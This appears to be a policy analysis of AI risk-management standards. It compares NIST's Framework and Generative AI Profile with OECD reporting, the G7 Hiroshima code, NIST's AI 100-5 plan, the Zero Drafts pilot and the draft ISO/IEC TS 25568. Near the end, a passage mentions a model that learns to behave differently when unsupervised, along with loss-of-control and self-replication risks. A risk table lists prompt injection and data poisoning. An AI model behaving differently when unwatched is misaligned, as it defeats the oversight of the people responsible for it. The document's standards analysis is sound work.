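The published analyses also offer little evidence that reporting organizations rely on NIST or ISO/IEC. In its summary, the OECD names its own Principles and the EU AI Act as guides that organizations use to classify risks, but it mentions no NIST or ISO/IEC document. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, Hersey (2025) also noticed the emphasis on EU legislation. Companies can still cite the Framework or ISO/IEC 42001 in their answers, and those that have followed either should have useful material for the sections on risk and governance.

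The OECD released version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It has separate tracks for model developers, application developers and deployers, a more structured format and coverage of AI agents (OECD, 2026). More than 50 organizations pledged to use it. By the end of November, the OECD's list contained 60 reports, 35 of them published since the start of October. Ten of the 35, including one from the Paris transport operator RATP, came from France, which had none in 2025. The French developer Mistral AI had pledged a report but did not yet appear on the list.

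### The case against voluntary reports, and the reply

Companies that report under this system choose what to disclose, and nobody verifies it. Hooker, an early sceptic quoted by the regulatory news service MLex, questioned how actionable voluntary commitments would be in the long term but saw some value in standard questions. Bogen and colleagues want stronger verification and doubt that public reporting alone can ensure good risk management.

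Participants told the OECD that ranking the reports would penalize honesty and discourage companies from taking part. Several found that preparing a report had clarified roles and improved communication among their technical, legal and executive teams.

The argument against ranking companies is persuasive, since a company that admits a failure could rank below one that hides it. But it doesn't address verification. An outsider could check, without ranking companies, whether each one runs the tests it describes. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors check such things, although their evidence usually stays private. A customer would learn most from an audited public report.

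### The ordered revision of the Framework

Some of the overlap between NIST's guidance and the other two texts may not last. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from the Framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a slide deck from March, lists this among the agency's tasks. In late August 2026, NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) page still described the revised version as "in progress", so the 2023 text remains current until NIST publishes the revision.

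The instruction covers the Framework and doesn't mention the Profile, but three of the Profile's twelve risks touch the same subjects. All three have close matches in the OECD and G7 texts:

| Profile risk | OECD Principles, 2024 text | Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|
| Information integrity | 1.2: address misinformation and disinformation; 1.4: strengthen information integrity where feasible | Action 1: disinformation as a threat to democratic values; action 8: research on it |
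| Harmful bias or homogenization | 1.2: non-discrimination and fairness; 1.5: harmful bias among the risks to manage | Action 1: bias and discrimination; action 11: data quality as a way to reduce bias |
| Environmental impacts | 1.1: protect natural environments | Action 8: manage environmental and climate impacts |

The OECD and G7 texts only partly match NIST's list of risks. Neither mentions homogenization, NIST's term for AI output that becomes too uniform. Action 9 of the G7 code treats the climate as a reason to build AI, while the Profile lists AI's own energy use and carbon emissions as a risk.

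How much the revision affects these matches depends on how NIST interprets its instructions. Govern 3, the Framework's category on workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, is an obvious candidate for removal. It is less clear whether NIST would remove the material on harmful bias, because testing whether a model works worse in some dialects is not a DEI programme in the usual sense. NIST could also keep Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, and delete only explicit references to climate change. If it removed the whole subcategory, the Profile's actions under Measure 2.12 would no longer correspond to an outcome in the Framework.

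The revision can't change the OECD or G7 texts. The United States belongs to both groups, and as an OECD member it has a political commitment to principles that include addressing misinformation. An American company that wants official guidance on misinformation may eventually find it in those texts rather than in the Framework.

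## AI 100-5: NIST's plan to move from crosswalks to shared standards

A crosswalk can go out of date when either of its two documents changes, and each new pair of documents needs a new table. NIST would prefer to rely less on crosswalks and more on standards that many countries have agreed on. It explained why in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) ("the Standards Plan"), published the same day as the Profile.

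### Mandate and aims

In Executive Order 14110, which also led to the Profile, President Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to establish a plan for promoting and developing AI standards globally. NIST released a draft of the plan, AI 100-5, in April 2024 and revised it after receiving 57 comments.

By "standards" NIST means consensus standards, so neither the Framework nor the Profile is one. They are material from which a standards body could make one. Most of the plan's recommendations are for companies, universities and civil society as well as federal agencies, because private organizations lead standards work in the United States and the government is only one participant. NIST has four aims:

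1. Standards should have a sound scientific basis and be easy to adopt.
2. They should reflect the needs of people in many countries, including poorer ones.
3. Standards bodies should write them openly and by consensus.
4. Work on them should strengthen relations between countries.

### The three tiers

NIST sorted possible topics into three tiers using four criteria: whether there is a clear and widely recognized need for a standard, how much international involvement would improve it, how much difference a timely standard would make, and whether the science is good enough. It applied the criteria by judgement, without scores, and expected the ranking to change as knowledge improved.

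| Tier | Examples | Why NIST put them there |
|---|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready | Terminology, testing methods, the origins of digital content, risk management, security and privacy, training data, incident response | Enough research exists to start on at least part of each topic |
| Needed, but requiring more scientific work or maturity | Energy use of AI models, conformity assessment, shared test datasets | Measurement methods are unsettled, or another standard has to come first |
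| Needed, but requiring significant foundational work | Explainability, human-AI configuration, performance of AI hardware | Researchers lack good evidence or measures of what works |

The four considerations behind the Profile all have counterparts in the top tier, but some are only partly ready to standardize. NIST thought that methods for recording metadata about content provenance might be mature enough, while watermarking and the detection of synthetic content needed more study. It also thought some general testing methods were ready but red-teaming protocols might not be. Two of the Profile's twelve risks are in lower tiers, with energy use in the second and human-AI configuration in the third. A company that wants an agreed test for over-reliance on a chatbot may therefore wait a long time.

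NIST put risk management in the top tier because the Framework, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 already existed. It called such process-oriented documents especially important while there are no agreed metrics for judging performance. SC 42 had done far more to standardize how a company organizes its testing than to standardize the tests themselves. As of June 2024, only 3 of its 28 published projects and 4 of its 33 unfinished ones focused on measurement, and none covered measuring deployed systems' effects on society.

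### The argument about crosswalks

In section 5.3 of the plan, NIST calls crosswalks helpful but argues that international consensus standards tend to be more efficient, more durable and more acceptable across borders than "multiple frameworks and crosswalks".

The Framework, the Profile, the two ISO/IEC standards, the OECD Principles and the Hiroshima code make fifteen possible pairs, so a full set of crosswalks would need fifteen tables. If one shared standard covered what they have in common, six tables would be enough, one for each document. A revision of the Hiroshima code would then affect one table instead of five.

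The drawback, NIST concedes, is that consensus standards typically take much longer to produce. It also acknowledges that governments have taken separate approaches partly because AI changes quickly and international standards on some key topics are scarce. It advises identifying ideas that the frameworks share and taking them to standards bodies sooner. Until that works, NIST expects crosswalks to "continue to add value".

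A standard written before the science is ready may be ill-founded or even counterproductive, but if it comes too late, companies may have already settled on other practices. As a compromise, NIST suggests guidelines and technical reports, which committees can finish faster but with less thorough consensus.

Shared standards would reduce the number of crosswalk tables, but a shared standard can be as vague as a crosswalk. ISO/IEC 42001 is a consensus standard, yet it has no equivalent of the Profile's citation check. Requiring agreement among many countries may make such gaps more likely, because delegates who can't agree on a specific test can often still agree on a general duty to test.

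Regional law also limits what an international standard can replace. The European committee on AI standards, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, adopts some ISO/IEC texts, but in 2024 it was also drafting its own standard on AI risk management. The European Commission had asked it for standards to support the EU AI Act. Once the EU has referenced such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. A company that sells in Europe will therefore still want to know how the European text relates to ISO/IEC 23894.

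### Two comments on the draft

Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 American chief executives, supported the plan but wanted NIST to stress the American model of working with industry. It noted that NIST's draft had described "top-down" approaches to standards as slow. In the final text, NIST contrasts the American system with government-directed systems, but it describes formal standards development in general as a relatively long process and doesn't claim that industry-led committees finish sooner.

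Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, wanted more help with proving compliance. Gamboa (2024), in *Credo AI's Comments on NIST’s Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, proposed mutual recognition agreements between countries, a standard for auditing AI risk management, and standard formats for model and data cards, which are short descriptions of a model or dataset. The final plan puts model and data cards in the top tier. Conformity assessment is in the second tier because auditors can't check conformity with practices that nobody has defined yet. The plan's recommended activities do not include mutual recognition agreements.

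Gamboa also reported that some government agencies struggled to understand when and how to adopt the Framework or the Profile. AI 100-5 recommends developing and sharing tools for implementing standards and guidelines, but it doesn't address this problem directly.

### After the order's revocation

Executive Order 14110 required NIST to report to the president on priority actions within 180 days of publishing the plan, by 22 January 2025. That requirement lapsed when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January.

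NIST kept the plan after the order ended and issued a new edition in April 2025. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) describes the edition's changes as minor and editorial. NIST still presented the three tiers as its priorities in a March 2026 slide deck, *The International AI Standards Landscape*.

The policy around the plan changed more. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which NIST quotes in the same slides, the White House told the State and Commerce departments to use America's position in standards bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches to AI governance that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

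This fits awkwardly with the Standards Plan, in which NIST wrote that countries will adopt a standard widely only if they see it as neutral, without favouring specific nations. An American delegate who defends a clause because it reflects American values gives other delegations a reason to doubt its neutrality. The 2024 plan also promoted values, since NIST wanted participants to reflect their human rights commitments in standards work. But it based those commitments on international agreements that many governments had already signed, which makes them easier to defend in an international committee.

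The conflict should matter less for technical subjects, because a sound method for testing a model is useful to a Chinese or French company no matter who proposed it.

### The Zero Drafts pilot

NIST's main attempt to speed up standards is the AI Standards Zero Drafts pilot, which it began in March 2025. People involved in AI standards had repeatedly told NIST that they needed standards quickly and that the work needed a wider range of experts. These demands pull against each other, because consulting more people usually takes longer. NIST's solution is to do much of the consulting and drafting before a standards body starts its formal process:

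1. NIST proposes topics and asks which ones matter most and how broad each should be.
2. For each topic it selects, it releases a concept paper or outline and collects comments.
3. It publishes an initial draft and revises it through further rounds of comment.
4. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new standard.

The standards body can still change the text, and NIST expects that it would.

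NIST offered four topics and chose two: testing, and the documentation of AI datasets and models. It set aside a map of AI concepts and terms, and technical measures, such as watermarks, against the risks of synthetic content. The Profile and the Hiroshima code both emphasize the origins of content, so a shared standard on that subject could have replaced part of a crosswalk between them. NIST may return to synthetic content if it extends the pilot.

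The documentation draft is further along. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), released that September, proposed covering datasets and models but not whole AI systems, which had been a possible part of the original topic. It also followed ISO/IEC wording conventions, which should make the text easier for a committee such as SC 42 to take over.

The first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out in July 2026. It provides templates that developers can use to describe their models and datasets to the public. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which runs SC 42's secretariat, says in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) that the templates should make such descriptions more comparable and help organizations that lack the resources to design their own. NIST accepted comments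 for the next version until 16 September. That version may be the last before NIST submits the text.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, objected to the narrower scope. It argued that many of AI's most significant risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The objection is a good one for generative AI. A legal research assistant may combine a language model with a search tool and a database of cases, and it may give a false citation because the search returned the wrong case. Documentation of the model alone wouldn't reveal that problem. But NIST wants topics that are well defined and mature enough to standardize, and a draft on models and datasets will probably meet that condition sooner than one on whole systems.

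Work on testing has moved more slowly. NIST (2025) released an outline of a general framework for choosing tests, designed to fit with current and future ISO/IEC testing standards. At the end of July 2026, NIST's project page still had only the outline. In August, NIST released a separate draft on designing evaluations, AI 200-2, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for building custom assessments. NIST had cited AI 200-2 in the Standards Plan two years earlier as a forthcoming basis for measurement standards.

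It is too early to tell whether zero drafts save time. The pilot took 16 months to produce its first full draft, and formal standardization has not begun. If a committee accepted the text at the end of 2026 and worked on a 24-month schedule, the standard would appear at the end of 2028. A well-prepared draft might shorten that schedule, which is the pilot's aim, but it would have to save more than a year to make up for the time NIST has already spent.

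### A test case: ISO/IEC TS 25568

SC 42 is already writing ISO/IEC TS 25568, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, which covers the same subject as the Profile. It is planned as a technical specification, a type of document that ISO and IEC use for subjects still under technical development.

ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), an early version of the proposal, lists China's national standards body, SAC, as the proposer and Qing An, who has an Alibaba email address, as project leader. By October 2024, when ISO/IEC's ballot form of the same title (2024) went to national bodies, SC 42 had become the formal proposer, with an ANSI contact, and Qing An remained project leader.

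The case for the project was that existing standards are too general. According to the proposal, ISO/IEC 23894 has no objectives or risk sources specific to generative AI, ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls for generative AI's particular risks, and existing ISO standards don't identify who is responsible for dealing with those risks. The citation example showed the lack of controls in ISO/IEC 42001.

A June 2024 outline, included with the early proposal, gives eight objectives, from human autonomy to security. It lists sources of risk at each stage of a system's life and who should deal with them. Most of these sources are familiar from older AI, though some have become worse or changed. The outline marks only two as new: generated content, and reinforcement learning with human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour.

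The outline has much in common with the Profile:

| Profile risk | Closest passage in the 2024 outline |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | 5.3: easier access to CBRN information |
| Confabulation | 5.5: truthful content, without hallucinations |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | 5.4: dangerous or violent recommendations, encouragement of self-harm |
| Data privacy | 5.6: personal information in training data and output |
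| Environmental impacts | No passage on AI's own energy use or emissions |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | 5.8: biased content, homogenization and unequal performance |
| Human-AI configuration | 5.3: emotional entanglement; 5.4: addiction |
| Information integrity | 5.3: false or misleading information at scale |
| Information security | 5.3: hacking, malware and phishing; 5.9: prompt injection and data poisoning |
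| Intellectual property | 5.6: copyright in training data and output |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | 5.3: the same kinds of content |
| Value chain and component integration | 6.1: third-party plug-ins; 6.2: responsibilities at each stage |

Some of the wording is also close. The outline refers to "emotional entanglement between humans and GAI systems", using NIST's abbreviation although it says "generative AI" elsewhere. Its phrase "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content" is almost identical to the name of a Profile risk. NIST had posted its draft of the Profile on 29 April 2024, two months before the date of the outline, so the drafters could have read it. The similar wording makes borrowing plausible, but the bibliography lists only ISO/IEC documents, and both texts may have drawn on the same earlier work.

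The outline also includes a risk that, like the self-replication the G7 mentions, falls outside the limits NIST set for the Profile. Objective 5.2 is partly about avoiding "uncontrollable model autonomy", and one example is a model that learns to behave differently when people are not supervising it. If the passage stays in the final version, companies will have international guidance on loss of control, from a project that China proposed, before the subject appears in NIST's own list of generative AI risks.

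Other passages may be harder to agree on. Under objective 5.5, generated content should "align with mainstream social values and objective laws". Mainstream values differ between countries, and a government could use such a clause to justify censorship. American delegates following the AI Action Plan would have reason to oppose it.

In 2024 the most useful clauses, on risk analysis, risk treatment and controls, had headings but no text, so the outline named hallucination without giving a control for it. How much the document adds to ISO/IEC 42001 will depend on the eventual controls. If they include checking citations, a company could add that control to its statement of applicability. A certification auditor could then examine whether the company checks citations, even though the guidance can't be certified on its own.

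The project is almost nine months behind schedule. Under the proposal, a committee draft, the first version for formal comment by national bodies, was due in August 2025 and publication in January 2027. ISO/IEC's 2026 catalogue entry dates the start of the committee draft stage to 8 May 2026. If the remaining steps take as long as originally planned, the document will appear in October 2027, more than three years after the Profile.

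NIST contributes to TS 25568 but doesn't lead it. In its March 2026 slides, NIST lists it among more than a dozen international projects it contributes to, most of them in SC 42. Others include guidance on applying ISO/IEC 42001, an amendment adding generative AI to SC 42's terminology standard, and a series on AI testing that includes two parts on red-teaming.

NIST marks itself as editor of only one project on the list, ISO/IEC 25870, a data format for reporting AI incidents. This project may be a better opportunity to turn the Profile's advice into a standard, since NIST could start from the report fields in GV-4.3-002. With an agreed format, a company could record an incident once and send the same report to customers and authorities in several countries, although national laws would still set the reporting deadlines.
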